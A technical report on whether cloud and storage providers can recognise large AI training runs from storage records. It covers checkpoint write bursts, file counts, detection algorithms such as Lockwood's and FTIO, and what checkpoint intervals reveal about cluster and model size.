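A multi-level system uses global storage as a backup for less common failures. PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint: Efficient Checkpointing in Large-Scale Jobs* explains that delays in shared storage limit how often large runs can save, so Google and PyTorch developed a version of Distributed Checkpoint (DCP) that saves frequently to local storage. *FastPersist* (2024) describes a system that saved after every training step and slowed training by less than 5 percent. Maurya and colleagues note that the tests of this system mainly used drives inside the servers rather than shared storage.

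Suppose a run saves a checkpoint to its servers' own drives every ten minutes and copies every sixth one to global storage in the background. Training pauses only for the local save or, if that save is also asynchronous, for the copy into main memory.

If the training software crashes but the servers survive, the run reloads its latest local copy and loses five minutes of work on average. If a server dies, the run must return to the last complete checkpoint in global storage, unless other servers hold copies of the lost shards. If this happens during a drain, the half-written global copy is unusable, and the run must use the previous global checkpoint.

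This run produces one burst an hour at global storage, and the five local saves between bursts don't appear there. The spacing of the bursts therefore shows how often the run drains checkpoints to global storage, but gives only a lower limit on how often it saves them.

### One checkpoint, thousands of files

A checkpoint is one logical object, but it usually reaches storage as many files. DeepSpeed writes each shard to its own file so that the processes can work in parallel without waiting for each other. Gossman, Maurya and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* that this produces hundreds to thousands of files per checkpoint. Even a 3-billion-parameter model on four GPUs produces more than a hundred files, totaling about 42 GB.

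The number of files can reflect the model's structure. In the 2026 tests of DataStates-LLM, DeepSpeed wrote 132, 140 and 172 files of weights for models with 30, 32 and 40 layers. These counts equal 4 × (layers + 3), where 4 is the number of GPUs that share each layer. The extra three files per GPU probably hold parts outside the layers, such as the token tables. DeepSpeed also wrote one optimizer file per GPU. A provider that logs file creation might therefore learn something about a model's design as well as its size, at least if it knows which software the tenant uses.

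Other software divides the data differently. TorchSnapshot splits large arrays into 512 MB chunks and writes each to its own file, so an 11.2 TB checkpoint would need more than 20,000 files. In ByteCheckpoint, every process writes at least three files, so the run on 8,960 GPUs would produce about 27,000.

Creating so many files strains the storage system. A shared file system usually has separate servers for metadata, the record of each file's name, size and location. Every new file requires several metadata operations, and thousands of processes may request them within the same second. ByteDance's engineers traced slower-than-expected uploads to metadata. Their software uploads each file in several parts at once and then joins the parts by editing the metadata, but the storage system was joining them one file at a time. Fixing this and removing some unnecessary checks reduced the longest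 metadata delay for a file from 3 seconds to 0.15 seconds.

The shards can also be merged into fewer files. Gossman and colleagues compared one file per array, one file per process, and one shared file for the whole checkpoint. The merged layouts were up to 34 percent faster with large, uniform blocks of test data, but only a little faster with data arranged like real 3-, 7- and 13-billion-parameter checkpoints. Real checkpoints contain many small arrays of irregular size, and the benchmark still wrote each one separately, which removed much of the benefit of having fewer files. A shared file also requires coordination, because each process needs the sizes of the earlier processes' data before it can start writing.

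With a single shared file, the benchmark wrote up to 3.9 times as fast as DataStates-LLM and up to 7.6 times as fast as TorchSnapshot. These figures overstate the gain from merging files alone, because the benchmark does less work than a full checkpointing system. The tests also used at most 16 processes. Still, saves could apparently be much faster on existing hardware, which would make write bursts shorter and raise their peak throughput.

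Merging files removes the clues an observer could get from their number and size. The total number of bytes stays the same apart from some padding, so measuring total volume works equally well with one file or 27,000.

### How drain speed shapes a burst

A model with 800 billion parameters has a full checkpoint of 11.2 TB at 14 bytes per parameter. To drain it in 3.6 minutes, or 216 seconds, the cluster has to write about 52 GB per second. Over 20 minutes, it needs only about 9 GB per second. If the run drains one checkpoint an hour, the possibilities look like this:

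| Drain duration | Rate during the drain | Overlap | Average rate over the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 minutes | 52 GB/s | 6% | 3.1 GB/s |
| 20 minutes | 9.3 GB/s | 33% | 3.1 GB/s |
| 60 minutes | 3.1 GB/s | 100% | 3.1 GB/s |

Overlap is the drain duration divided by the interval between drains. The average rate equals the peak rate times the overlap, so a developer who makes the drain longer lowers the peak without changing the total. A detector that looks only for high peaks could miss the 20-minute drain on a busy storage system. One that adds up the bytes would get 11.2 TB in both cases, if it can separate them from other traffic. At 100 percent overlap, there are no gaps between the bursts, and gaps are the easiest way to tell where one checkpoint ends and the next begins.

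A developer can accept a much slower drain in an asynchronous run than in a synchronous one. In a synchronous run, the 3.6-minute drain would leave the cluster idle for 6 percent of every hour, and the 20-minute drain would leave it idle for a third. An asynchronous run that pauses for one second loses less than 0.03 percent of the hour with either drain.

A slow drain still has a cost when something fails, because the new checkpoint is unusable until the drain is complete. Wan and colleagues estimate the average loss per failure as

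lost time = saving time + loading time + half the checkpoint interval

If checkpoints drain hourly, a failure sets training back by an average of 33.6 minutes when the drain takes 3.6 minutes and 50 minutes when it takes 20, not counting loading time. On a cluster with a failure every three hours, like the one that trained Llama 3, the slower drain would waste about 16 more minutes per failure, or about 9 percent of the cluster's time. A developer who relies on global storage for every recovery will therefore want to drain quickly, even though the writes no longer hold up training. A multi-level system recovers from most failures without global storage, so a slow drain wastes much less time and the developer is freer to spread the writes out.

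Some developers also hurry because other jobs are waiting for the checkpoint. At ByteDance, evaluation jobs typically download a new checkpoint soon after it arrives, to test the model while training continues. Over six months, the company counted 19,844 cases in which an evaluation job had to rearrange a checkpoint to fit its own set of GPUs, compared with 1,870 in which a pretraining run did so to resume. On such a cluster, a burst of reads would often follow the burst of writes, and it would be smaller because an evaluation needs only the weights.

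## Can training runs be recognised in a storage system's records?

Training runs can be recognised in a storage system's records, at least on clusters already known to be for training. Glenn Lockwood, who works for the storage company VAST Data, used storage telemetry alone to find 931 training jobs on 22 clusters, and described the method in *A Demand-Side Approach to Modeling Data Path Requirements for Training*, an August 2026 talk. Lockwood did not measure how often the method misclassifies other work as training or misses a run. A provider would need both figures before using the method on a tenant whose work is unknown.

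### What the records contain

A storage system's simplest records are running totals of the bytes that clients write and read, and a figure for how much of its capacity is full. The write total shows the height, length and spacing of write bursts, and the capacity figure shows whether those bursts left more data stored. A training run that saves a new 5 TB checkpoint next to the previous one raises both figures, while a program that writes 5 TB over old files raises only the write total.

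Storage systems can also record the size of each file or object and the account that wrote it. The most detailed records are request logs, which have an entry for every operation. ByteDance keeps such logs for the storage behind its training clusters, and each entry gives the file's path, operation type, request size, start and end times, and delay. *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 30,000 traces of training jobs gathered there over 90 days and examines five in detail.

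With a log like this, an operator can add up the files written to one directory instead of inferring a checkpoint from a rise in total writes. A directory called "step_5000/optimizer" would be almost conclusive evidence of a checkpoint, although tenants can name their files however they like.

A tenant can encrypt the contents and scramble the file names, but encrypted data is about as long as the original, and the storage system needs the size and timing of each write to accept it. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same leak of size and timing in a Google system that analyzes private data across several servers. Anyone monitoring the network can see how long an encrypted message is and when a server sends it. In an early version of the software, a message was 190 bytes long if a user's data fell into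 an existing category and 217 bytes if it started a new one, so an attacker could learn something about one person without decrypting anything. Google's engineers fixed this by adding a random amount of padding.

Padding works well for hiding 27 bytes, but hiding a checkpoint of several terabytes would take a comparable volume of extra data or a long delay. Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*. It applies when two activities produce measurably different traffic and the system limits how far it will distort that traffic, since padding adds data and delay slows the system. If the difference is large enough compared with the distortion allowed, an observer always learns something about which activity is taking place. The theorem guarantees only that the leak is greater than zero, so it doesn't establish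 how accurate a provider's detector would be.

### Who has the records

A cloud provider sees the most when the tenant uses the provider's own store. Tarasov (2025), in *Storage for AI in Public Clouds*, describes the Vela clusters, where IBM Research trains its Granite models in IBM's public cloud. A typical job there reads training data from one "bucket" (a named container of objects) and writes checkpoints to another. Tarasov says the checkpoint bucket gets many periodic writes and infrequent reads, so the object store's operator could recognize its purpose quite easily.

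The object store accepted about 5 GB per second, which was too slow once checkpoints had grown from 100 GB to 1 TB. The researchers built their own shared file system by installing IBM's Storage Scale software on 16 rented virtual servers, each with six network-attached volumes. This tripled the write speed to 15 GB per second, so a 1 TB checkpoint took about 67 seconds instead of 200.

Any cloud customer could do the same for the same reason, and the provider would lose detail even if the customer wasn't trying to hide anything. The provider would see data arriving on 96 volumes and would have to add up the amounts, without knowing which files the data belonged to. IBM's setup keeps one copy of the data, but a file system that kept two would double the apparent size of every checkpoint.

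IBM's file system also copies data to the object store in the background, so checkpoints reach the provider's store, but when and how fast they arrive depends on the copying software. Tarasov also describes a managed version in which the cloud provider's own engineers run a separate storage cluster for each tenant, which would give the provider file-level records again.

The storage often comes from an outside vendor. Voltage Park, which rents out bare-metal GPU servers, writes in *VAST improvements* that it made VAST's systems standard in all six of its data centers. A bare-metal provider can see little of the software its tenants run, but the tenants' shared storage runs on equipment they don't control. VAST receives telemetry from many customers, and Lockwood's 2026 analysis covers clusters at four cloud providers. A storage vendor may therefore be able to compare training runs across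 competing clouds, which no single provider can do.

| Where the checkpoint goes | Who has file-level records | What the cloud provider can see |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own store | Provider | Bytes, times, object sizes and request logs |
| A vendor's system in the provider's data center | Vendor, provider or both | Much the same, if the provider has access to the telemetry |
| A file system the tenant runs on rented volumes | Tenant | Bytes and times for each volume, but no files |
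| Drives inside the training servers | Tenant | Nothing in the storage records |

An operator also has to watch every kind of storage a cluster uses. In *LLM training without a parallel file system* (2025), Lockwood mentions working on one of the world's largest supercomputers, which had no parallel file system. Anyone monitoring only file systems there would have seen no checkpoints, even if the cluster was sending them to an object store.

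### VAST's 2025 analysis

Lockwood has published two analyses of VAST's telemetry, which cover different jobs and use different methods. The first, *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (October 2025), covers 40 training runs on 18 clusters at AI cloud providers, with more than 85,000 checkpoints in total. Every run used more than 1,024 GPUs. VAST does not observe the training servers, so Lockwood had to work out from the writes alone which checkpoints belonged together. Lockwood used a clustering algorithm, which groups similar data points, to assign checkpoints to runs, and took the center of each group as the checkpoint size.

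In one run, whose size Lockwood estimated at 800 billion parameters, a checkpoint reached VAST's storage every 40 minutes and took a median of 3.6 minutes to drain, or 9 percent of the interval. In almost all of the 40 runs, the median share was below 10 percent. Checkpoints drained at 50 to 200 GB per second, with no clear relation to the size of the model. A larger model is therefore more likely to produce a longer burst than a faster one, and a detector based only on peak speed would not pick out the largest runs.

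### The 2026 method

For the second analysis, Lockwood searched telemetry from clusters with a combined 140,000 GPU-years of operation. The algorithm has three steps.

1. It looks for moments when write bandwidth and capacity growth peak together.
2. It groups peaks into a series if their spacing is similar, to within a factor of 1.5, and filters out noise.
3. It joins successive series into one job if their spacing agrees to within a factor of 2 and no break lasts seven days or more.

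The first step excludes programs that write heavily but keep little. It could also exclude a training run that overwrites its old checkpoints, because the run's storage use would hardly grow. A run that deletes old checkpoints after each save should still pass, because its storage use rises during the save.

Suppose a run saves every 10 minutes. A delay that stretches one gap to 14 minutes does not break the series, because the limit is 15 minutes (1.5 times 10). If the algorithm misses one peak, the gap is 20 minutes and the series ends. The third step can join the series before the gap to the one after it, because both have 10-minute spacing. It can also join the two parts of a run that stopped for three days while engineers fixed a fault.

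The third step can split one training run into two jobs or join two runs into one. If the developer restarts the run with an interval of 25 minutes, the spacing has changed by a factor of 2.5 and the algorithm counts a second job. If the run ends and the same tenant starts training a different model two days later, saving every 15 minutes, the rules as the slides state them would join the two. The 931 "jobs" are therefore not necessarily 931 separate models or training runs. In the slides, "run" means each evenly spaced series, although one training run can contain several.

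The slides also give a total of 183 "wall-days" of training. This is more likely to be the calendar period that the telemetry covers than the combined length of all the jobs, which would make the average job less than five hours long. Over 183 calendar days, 140,000 GPU-years would mean about 280,000 GPUs, or nearly 13,000 per cluster, which is plausible for large training clusters.

### What the bursts looked like

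The median interval between drains was 10 minutes, but the intervals varied a lot, for reasons Lockwood mostly could not explain. The median overlap was 10.8 percent. The table below converts each overlap into a burst length, assuming a 10-minute interval.

| Position among the 931 jobs | Overlap | Burst length at a 10-minute interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1.4% | 8 seconds |
| 25th percentile | 4.8% | 29 seconds |
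| Median | 10.8% | 65 seconds |
| 75th percentile | 22.2% | 2.2 minutes |
| 95th percentile | 44.4% | 4.4 minutes |
| Maximum | 86% | 8.6 minutes |

Only 39 jobs, or about 4 percent, spent more than half their time draining checkpoints. The others had long gaps between bursts, which makes the bursts easier to separate. Measuring the speed of short bursts requires frequent samples. If the telemetry records one average per minute, an 8-second burst appears at about a seventh of its true speed. The byte total is still correct, so volume is a better signal than speed when telemetry is coarse.

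The typical overlap is higher than in the 2025 analysis, where nearly every run was below 10 percent. Lockwood studied different jobs and grouped the bursts differently, so developers may not have changed their habits.

Lockwood also looked at job starts and restarts. The records of a single job are noisy, so Lockwood took 733 restarts, rescaled time so that each job's checkpoint interval had the same length, and overlaid the records. This averages out unrelated traffic, which falls at random points, and reinforces anything tied to the checkpoint cycle. The writes peaked regularly, while the reads came in one burst at the start and showed no periodic pattern afterwards.

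The regular writes are expected, because the algorithm selected jobs that write regularly. The burst of reads is better evidence that these are training runs, because the algorithm as described doesn't use reads, and we would expect a training run to produce such a burst when it loads a saved checkpoint.

The writes also stand out partly because jobs don't regularly read from shared storage. According to Lockwood, a job usually copies its training data to the servers' own drives when it starts and reads it from there. This leaves the shared storage fairly quiet between checkpoints. In 86 percent of jobs, writes came closer to the storage system's maximum speed than reads did.

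In the five ByteDance jobs that Chen and colleagues studied in detail, each server read between 61 and 251 times as much data when loading a checkpoint as it wrote when saving one. In the large text model, for example, a server read 607 GB and wrote 7 GB. The servers together write only one copy of the state, but many of them load the same parts of it. In the design that Lockwood describes, a few servers read a single copy and pass it to the rest over the training network, so the servers read far less data from storage.

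ByteDance's evaluation jobs also load checkpoints regularly while training continues. The company's records would therefore show periodic reads throughout a run, unlike VAST's. A detector that required a small read burst at the start and quiet reads afterwards would work on the clusters Lockwood studied but could fail at ByteDance.

### Finding a rhythm mathematically

Lockwood's method measures the gaps between peaks, so it needs a rule for what counts as a peak. Supercomputer operators have developed another approach that doesn't need one. They want to predict when scientific programs will write, so that two large programs don't use the storage at the same time. *Capturing Periodic I/O Using Frequency Techniques* (Tarraf, Bandet and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for this called FTIO. It treats write speed over time as a signal, like a sound recording, and looks for the main frequency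 in it.

The tool measures the write speed at *N* evenly spaced moments, *x*₀ to *x*ₙ₋₁ with *n* = *N*, and applies a discrete Fourier transform. This breaks the signal down into waves that complete 1, 2, 3 and so on cycles during the recording. The strength of the wave with *k* cycles depends on

*X*ₖ = Σ *x*ₙ e^(−2πi*kn*/*N*), summed over *n* from 0 to *N* − 1

and its power *p*ₖ is proportional to the square of the size of *X*ₖ. If a run saves every 10 minutes, a one-day recording has a strong wave at *k* = 144, because a day contains 144 ten-minute intervals. The neighboring waves, with 143 and 145 cycles, correspond to intervals of 604 and 596 seconds, so a day of records gives quite a precise answer. A longer recording would make it more precise still.

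Every signal has some strongest wave, even if it is random noise. FTIO therefore also checks that the wave stands out, by calculating

*z*ₖ = (*p*ₖ − average power) / standard deviation of the power

A wave is a candidate if its *z*ₖ is at least 3 and at least 80 percent of the highest *z*ₖ. FTIO ignores candidates at double the frequency of another candidate, because short, sharp bursts naturally produce them. If one candidate remains, FTIO classifies the signal as periodic. If two remain, it classifies the signal as periodic but less regular, and reports the stronger candidate. If none or more than two remain, it classifies the signal as probably not periodic.

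FTIO can also split the record into pieces one period long and compare the volume of data in each, since a program can write at regular times but in varying amounts. Full checkpoints of one model are almost the same size, so the volumes should match closely for a training run.

Tarraf and colleagues tested the tool on artificial records made of real write bursts, each about 10 seconds long, separated by pauses. When the pauses were equal, every error in the estimated period was below 1 percent. When the processes in a burst did not start together, the average error rose to as much as 11 percent, and in extreme cases the error reached 100 percent. When the pauses varied in length, the median error stayed below 5.5 percent as long as their standard deviation was no more than half their average, and below 33 percent in the most irregular records. The error exceeded 200 percent in 26 of 3,400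 records.

These figures measure how accurately FTIO finds the period of a program that writes repeatedly, not how well it distinguishes training from other work.

Interruptions are a bigger problem for this approach than for Lockwood's. Tarraf and colleagues ran FTIO on a day-long record of a turbulence simulation that usually wrote about 7 GB at a time. A few much larger writes at irregular times made FTIO classify the whole record as non-periodic. When they used only the first 56,000 seconds, FTIO detected a period of 77 minutes with 85 percent confidence. A training run that crashes, restarts and changes its checkpoint interval could cause the same failure.

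*Improving I/O phase predictions in FTIO using hybrid wavelet-Fourier analysis* (Tarraf and Wolf, 2026) describes a newer version that can find the part of a record where the rhythm holds. It smooths the signal with a wavelet transform, which keeps track of when each frequency occurs, and then slides the main wave along the record to find where it fits. Tarraf and Wolf tested it on a deep-learning benchmark that wrote ten checkpoints of 35.4 GB each. The tool found a period of 27.65 seconds that applied from 85 to 370 seconds into the test, which is long enough for ten checkpoints. Tarraf and Wolf call the results promising but say the method needs more evaluation. The test used two servers and had none of the faults and competing traffic of a large cluster.

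Competing traffic matters because a storage operator often sees traffic from several programs at once. FTIO normally gets its data from inside a single program, although it can also use a file system's records. *Automatic Identification of Application I/O Signatures from Noisy Server-Side Traces* (Liu, Gunasekaran and colleagues) describes a tool that compares the storage system's logs with the job scheduler's record of when each program ran, and extracts one program's pattern. A provider that rents out bare-metal servers may not have the scheduler's record, because the tenant can run its own scheduler. The provider would then have to separate the traffic by account or network address.

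### How often would a detector be wrong?

Lockwood's results can't show whether training runs can be recognised in a storage system's records, because the analysis included only clusters already known to be used for training. Each cluster had more than 1,024 GPUs, and Lockwood kept only jobs with a single tenant or user and periodic checkpoint drains. These choices are sensible for measuring how much bandwidth training needs, but they gave the algorithm few opportunities to mistake something else for training. They also removed runs with irregular checkpoints or interference from other users' workloads from the sample without counting them as misses.

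Lockwood is also the only named author of both VAST analyses, including the workshop version of the first, *LLM training in practice* (2025), and works for VAST, which sells the storage. VAST's commercial interest is more in how much bandwidth customers think they need than in how well it can detect training, so there is no particular reason to doubt the count of jobs. But outsiders can't check the count without the telemetry.

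Supercomputer records give a rough idea of the risk of false alarms. Boito, Teylo and colleagues, in *A Deep Look Into the Temporal I/O Behavior of HPC Applications*, ran FTIO on about 370,000 traces from four machines. Between 7 and 26 percent of jobs read or wrote data periodically, in at least three bursts. The share was higher among the largest and longest jobs, at 31 percent on Intrepid and 52 percent on Blue Waters. No period was especially common, so an operator can't simply look for a typical checkpoint interval.

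The Blue Waters records date from 2019, when few if any of the jobs could have been training a large language model. Of the 1,077 largest jobs that Boito and colleagues tested, 51 percent wrote periodically. A detector that treated every large job with regular writes as training would have flagged about 550 of them, almost all wrongly. Lockwood's algorithm also requires capacity growth, and an operator could check the volume of each burst and look for reads at a restart. These extra checks should lower the false-alarm rate, but nobody has reported by how much.

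A detector can also miss a run because the run writes a lot of other data. Some ByteDance jobs save their logits, the raw scores behind the model's predictions, after every training step to help engineers find faults. In the large text model, each server wrote about 2 GB of logits per step, or about 400 GB over the 200 steps between checkpoints. Its share of each checkpoint was 7 GB. Saving a checkpoint would only have roughly doubled the server's total write rate, for 26 seconds out of every 28 minutes. Chen and colleagues say that this feature is often turned off for stable runs. A request log would separate the two kinds of files, but an operator with only a count of total bytes could easily overlook the checkpoints.

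To measure how many checkpoints a detector misses, researchers need to know when the checkpoints happened. Chen and colleagues know this because they matched the storage logs with timings from inside the training software. They plan to release the traces after anonymizing them, which would let outside researchers test a detector against real checkpoints. All of the traces come from training jobs, so measuring false alarms would also require records from large clusters doing other work.

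## What does the time between checkpoints reveal?

The time between checkpoints can show that one training run is still going, when the run stopped and restarted, and when its settings changed. It reveals little about the size of a cluster or a model.

An observer could work out the size of a cluster from its checkpoint interval if developers followed the formula for the best interval, but most don't seem to. The formula dates from 1974 and depends on how often the cluster fails, which depends on how many accelerators it has.

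### The best interval in theory

Saving checkpoints more often takes more time but reduces the work lost each time a run fails. In *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), Young worked out how to minimize the total time lost, and remarked that computer users had been relying on rules of thumb with little justification.

A shorter derivation comes from Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*. Let δ be the pause in training for each checkpoint, *M* the average time between failures, and *T* the checkpoint interval. Between one failure and the next, the run saves *M*/*T* checkpoints and pauses for δ each time. The failure can come at any point between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys half an interval of work. The time lost per failure is therefore

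loss = δ*M*/*T* + *T*/2

plus the time needed to restart, which doesn't depend on *T*. The loss is smallest where its derivative, −δ*M*/*T*² + 1/2, equals zero. This gives

*T* = √(2δ*M*)

At the best checkpoint interval, the run loses as much time to saving as to repeating work. Young's example was an IBM 360/50 that took 15 seconds to save and ran for 14.7 hours between failures, so its best interval was 21 minutes.

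Young's approximation assumes that failures are rare compared with checkpoints. Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, allowed for several failures in one interval and for failures during a restart. When δ is less than 2*M*, Daly's formula is

*T* = √(2δ*M*) × [1 + ⅓√(δ/2*M*) + ⅑(δ/2*M*)] − δ

If a checkpoint takes five minutes to save and the machine fails every 24 hours, Young's formula gives an interval of 120 minutes between checkpoints and Daly's gives 117. The difference matters only when failures come almost as often as checkpoints. If the machine failed every 15 minutes, the formulas would give 12.2 and 9.1 minutes.

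Daly also found that the time needed to restart has no effect on the best interval between checkpoints. Saxena and colleagues maximize the share of time a cluster spends on useful work, and in their formula restart time affects the interval. With hourly failures, a 30-second pause for each checkpoint and a 16-minute recovery, their formula gives an interval of 9.2 minutes, while Young's gives 7.7. *SPARe* (2026), which concerns training on more than 100,000 GPUs, adopts the formula from Saxena and colleagues for clusters that lose most of their time to restarts.

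### Llama 3 as a worked example

Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 GPUs, or one every 3.1 hours on average, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It traced about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Assuming, for illustration, that each checkpoint paused training for 90 seconds, Young's formula would give an interval of about 24 minutes between checkpoints. With an assumed pause of one second, the interval would be about 2.5 minutes.

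Other sources give shorter times between failures for the same run. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) gives 2.78 hours between hardware failures, which is 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, including 47 planned stops and those caused by software bugs. Lockwood uses 150 minutes in the 2025 analysis for VAST. That figure probably also includes all 466 interruptions but counts only the 90 percent of the time that Meta's cluster spent on useful training, since 54 × 24 × 0.9 / 466 is almost exactly 2.5 hours.

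The 419 unexpected interruptions are the better basis for choosing an interval, because an operator can save a checkpoint just before a planned stop and lose almost no work. A different basis would make little difference, though, because the formula takes a square root. Using 150 minutes shortens the best interval by only 10 percent.

The choice of rule matters much more. Lockwood suggests an interval of one-tenth of the time between interruptions, but calls the fraction relatively arbitrary. MLCommons suggests 20 checkpoints per expected failure. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* uses Young's formula with an estimated pause of about 2.5 seconds.

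| Rule, applied to Llama 3's cluster | Checkpoint interval |
|---|---|
| Young, with a 90-second pause | 24 minutes |
| Lockwood, one-tenth of the time between interruptions | 15 minutes |
| MLCommons, one-twentieth | 9.3 minutes |
| Epoch AI, with a 2.5-second pause | 4 minutes |
| Young, with a 1-second pause | 2.5 minutes |

The same cluster could thus have defensible intervals that differ by a factor of nearly ten. Doubling the cluster halves the interval under a fixed-fraction rule but shortens it by only 29 percent under Young's formula. MLCommons wrongly describes the effect of size as exponential. Its own figures rise in proportion to cluster size, from 155 checkpoints a day at 16,000 accelerators to 967 at 100,000.

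### Working back to the size of the cluster

SPARe cites measurements showing that, for jobs on more than 32 GPUs, the time between failures falls in proportion to the number of GPUs. Epoch AI calculates from the Llama 3 figures that one failure occurs per 50,000 GPU-hours. Putting this rate into Young's formula and solving for the number of GPUs, *g*, gives

*g* = 100,000 × δ / *T*²

with δ and *T* in hours. An interval of 2.5 minutes and a pause of one second imply 16,000 GPUs. The same interval with a 90-second pause implies 1.4 million. The pause happens on the training servers, so the storage operator can't measure it directly, and the length of the write burst is a poor substitute when saving is asynchronous.

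The trillion-parameter model Ling-1T shows the same problem. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives Young's formula in a slightly different form and reports a checkpoint interval of 48 minutes. That interval is best both for a run with a 48-second pause and one failure a day and for a run with a four-minute pause and five failures a day.

Even knowing the pause isn't enough if the developer ignores the formula. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) covers 55 days in late 2025 on the cluster that trained Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model. Lablup, one of five companies that jointly monitored the cluster, found 523 checkpoints by looking for spikes in writes to the shared storage. It used the spikes to estimate how long each save took, and counted an abnormal stop every 56 hours. Training had three phases, each using longer texts than the last. The last column below shows the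 result of the formula for *g* in each phase.

| Length of training text | Actual interval | Save time | Best interval (Young) | Cluster size implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 133.5 min | 18 s | 45 min | 101 GPUs |
| 32,000 tokens | 199 min | 32 s | 60 min | 80 GPUs |
| 100,000 tokens | 81.5 min | 30 s | 58 min | 452 GPUs |

The run used the same 480 GPUs throughout. An observer estimating that number from the time between checkpoints would have come close in the last phase but been wrong by a factor of five or six in the others. If training paused for less time than the writes took, the estimates would be even smaller.

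### What explains the intervals in practice

Lockwood tested the link across the 931 training jobs in the 2026 analysis by measuring how much of the variation in the interval each of 18 quantities explained. The number of GPUs in the cluster explained 2 percent, so predictions based on it would have squared errors only 2 percent smaller than guessing the average interval for every job. Model size explained 8 percent, and the identity of the cluster explained 16 percent, the most of any usable predictor. Lockwood could not explain 63 percent of the variation and concludes that users "seem to pick checkpoint intervals arbitrarily."

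These percentages come from separate tests and overlap, so they can't be added together. Knowing which cluster a job ran on usually means knowing how many GPUs the cluster has, so the 16 percent includes most of the 2 percent. Most of the difference between clusters must come from something besides the number of GPUs, such as other hardware or their users' habits.

Checkpoint intervals were slightly shorter on larger clusters, as the formula predicts, but longer for larger models. If developers trained larger models on bigger, more failure-prone clusters and saved more often to compensate, one would expect those models to have shorter intervals.

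The 2 percent figure probably understates how closely the interval follows job size. Lockwood used the GPU count of the whole cluster, so a job on 2,000 GPUs in a 16,000-GPU cluster counted as 16,000. The analysis also covered only checkpoints that reached global storage. But an observer at the storage system has the same limits, so the weak result still applies there. A cloud provider usually knows how many accelerators it has rented out, so the interval would have been more useful to a storage vendor, which may not know.

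### Why developers can ignore the formula

With asynchronous saving, a poorly chosen interval wastes little time. Saxena and colleagues point out that only the time when training stops counts as δ, even if the background write takes several minutes. On Llama 3's cluster, a run with a one-second pause would lose 1.3 percent of its time at the best interval of 2.5 minutes and 2.9 percent at ten minutes, not counting restarts. With a 90-second pause, it would lose 13 percent at the best interval and 27 percent at one four times as long, so a developer who saves synchronously has a much stronger reason to get the interval right. Solar Open's interval was three times the best value in the main phase of training, which wasted less than 1 percent of the cluster's time.

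The formula is even less useful for copies to global storage. Copying hardly pauses training, so δ and the best interval are both near zero, which would mean copying continuously. In practice, bandwidth and disk space limit how often a run can copy its checkpoints. A run that copied Llama 3's 5.7 TB checkpoint every 2.5 minutes would write 38 GB per second continuously and fill 3.3 petabytes a day.

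Developers also have little need to drain checkpoints so often. Lockwood cites figures from Meta showing that only about 5 percent of Llama 3's failures involved the loss of a whole server and the checkpoint data on it. The interval between global checkpoints therefore depends mainly on how much risk the developer will accept from these rare failures.

Some developers choose an interval for reasons unrelated to failures. According to *LLM360 K2* (2025), the team behind K2, a 65-billion-parameter model, decided to save 360 checkpoints over the whole run. They apparently chose that number to match the name of their project, LLM360. Others adjust the interval based on experience. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes early training runs that lost a lot of progress when they restarted. When the same organization trained a 123-billion-parameter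 model a month later, it saved more often.

Developers also tend to set the interval in training steps, so its length in minutes depends on the run's speed. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes training the Swiss model Apertus 70B on up to 4,096 GPUs. The team used the Young and Daly formulas and settled on an interval of 250 steps, which is about 24 minutes at the reported speed of 723 tokens per second per GPU and 16.8 million tokens per step. On half as many GPUs, those 250 steps would take nearly twice as long, whereas Young's formula would lengthen the interval by only 41 percent.

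### One run or many

The interval is weak evidence of size, but a steady rhythm is evidence that the same job is continuing. In the main phase of Solar Open's training, the median interval across 466 checkpoints was 133.5 minutes, with a standard deviation of only 5.4 minutes. A storage operator who saw bursts of the same size at such regular intervals for weeks could reasonably conclude that they came from one run.

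The timing of checkpoint writes could help a provider tell one large run from twenty small ones, which compute accounting alone can't do. Twenty simultaneous runs would produce twenty overlapping series of bursts, while twenty successive runs would produce breaks. A restarted run also produces a break, but it has to load a full checkpoint before it continues, which a new run doesn't need to do. One unbroken series makes a single large run much more likely but doesn't prove it, because a developer who starts training a similar model with the same settings could produce the same series. The time from the first burst to the last, plus about one interval for the work before the first save, gives the approximate length of the run.

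### Stops and restarts

A failure leaves a gap of a predictable kind. The run returns to its last checkpoint, repeats the lost work, and then continues to the next save. If it counts the interval in steps, then

gap between checkpoints = normal interval + lost work + recovery time

Suppose a run saves every 40 minutes, fails 25 minutes after a save, and takes 10 minutes to recover. The next checkpoint arrives 75 minutes after the last one. The extra 35 minutes are the total time lost to the failure, so an observer can estimate such losses from checkpoint times alone.

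When a run restarts, it reloads its state in a burst of reads, which helps an observer separate the lost work from the recovery. On Solar Open's cluster, servers read at an average of 151 GB per second during restarts, and loading took about half an hour. Reads then fell almost to zero. Storage records alone can't show exactly when training failed, only that it happened after the last checkpoint and before the reads began. Lablup had the exact times from the training logs and calculated that 23 abnormal stops lost an average of 59 minutes of work each, slightly less than half the usual interval between checkpoints.

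How often a run restarts may be a better guide to cluster size than the checkpoint interval, because developers don't choose how often their hardware fails. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 21.9-day run on 6,144 GPUs with 103 recoveries, or one every 5.1 hours. At Epoch AI's rate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, that would imply about 9,800 GPUs. The same calculation for Solar Open's 56 hours gives about 890. These estimates are too high by factors of 1.6 and 1.9, but they are much closer than most of the estimates from Solar Open's checkpoint interval. Two runs are too few to establish the method, and it doesn't work if a run recovers without reading from global storage.

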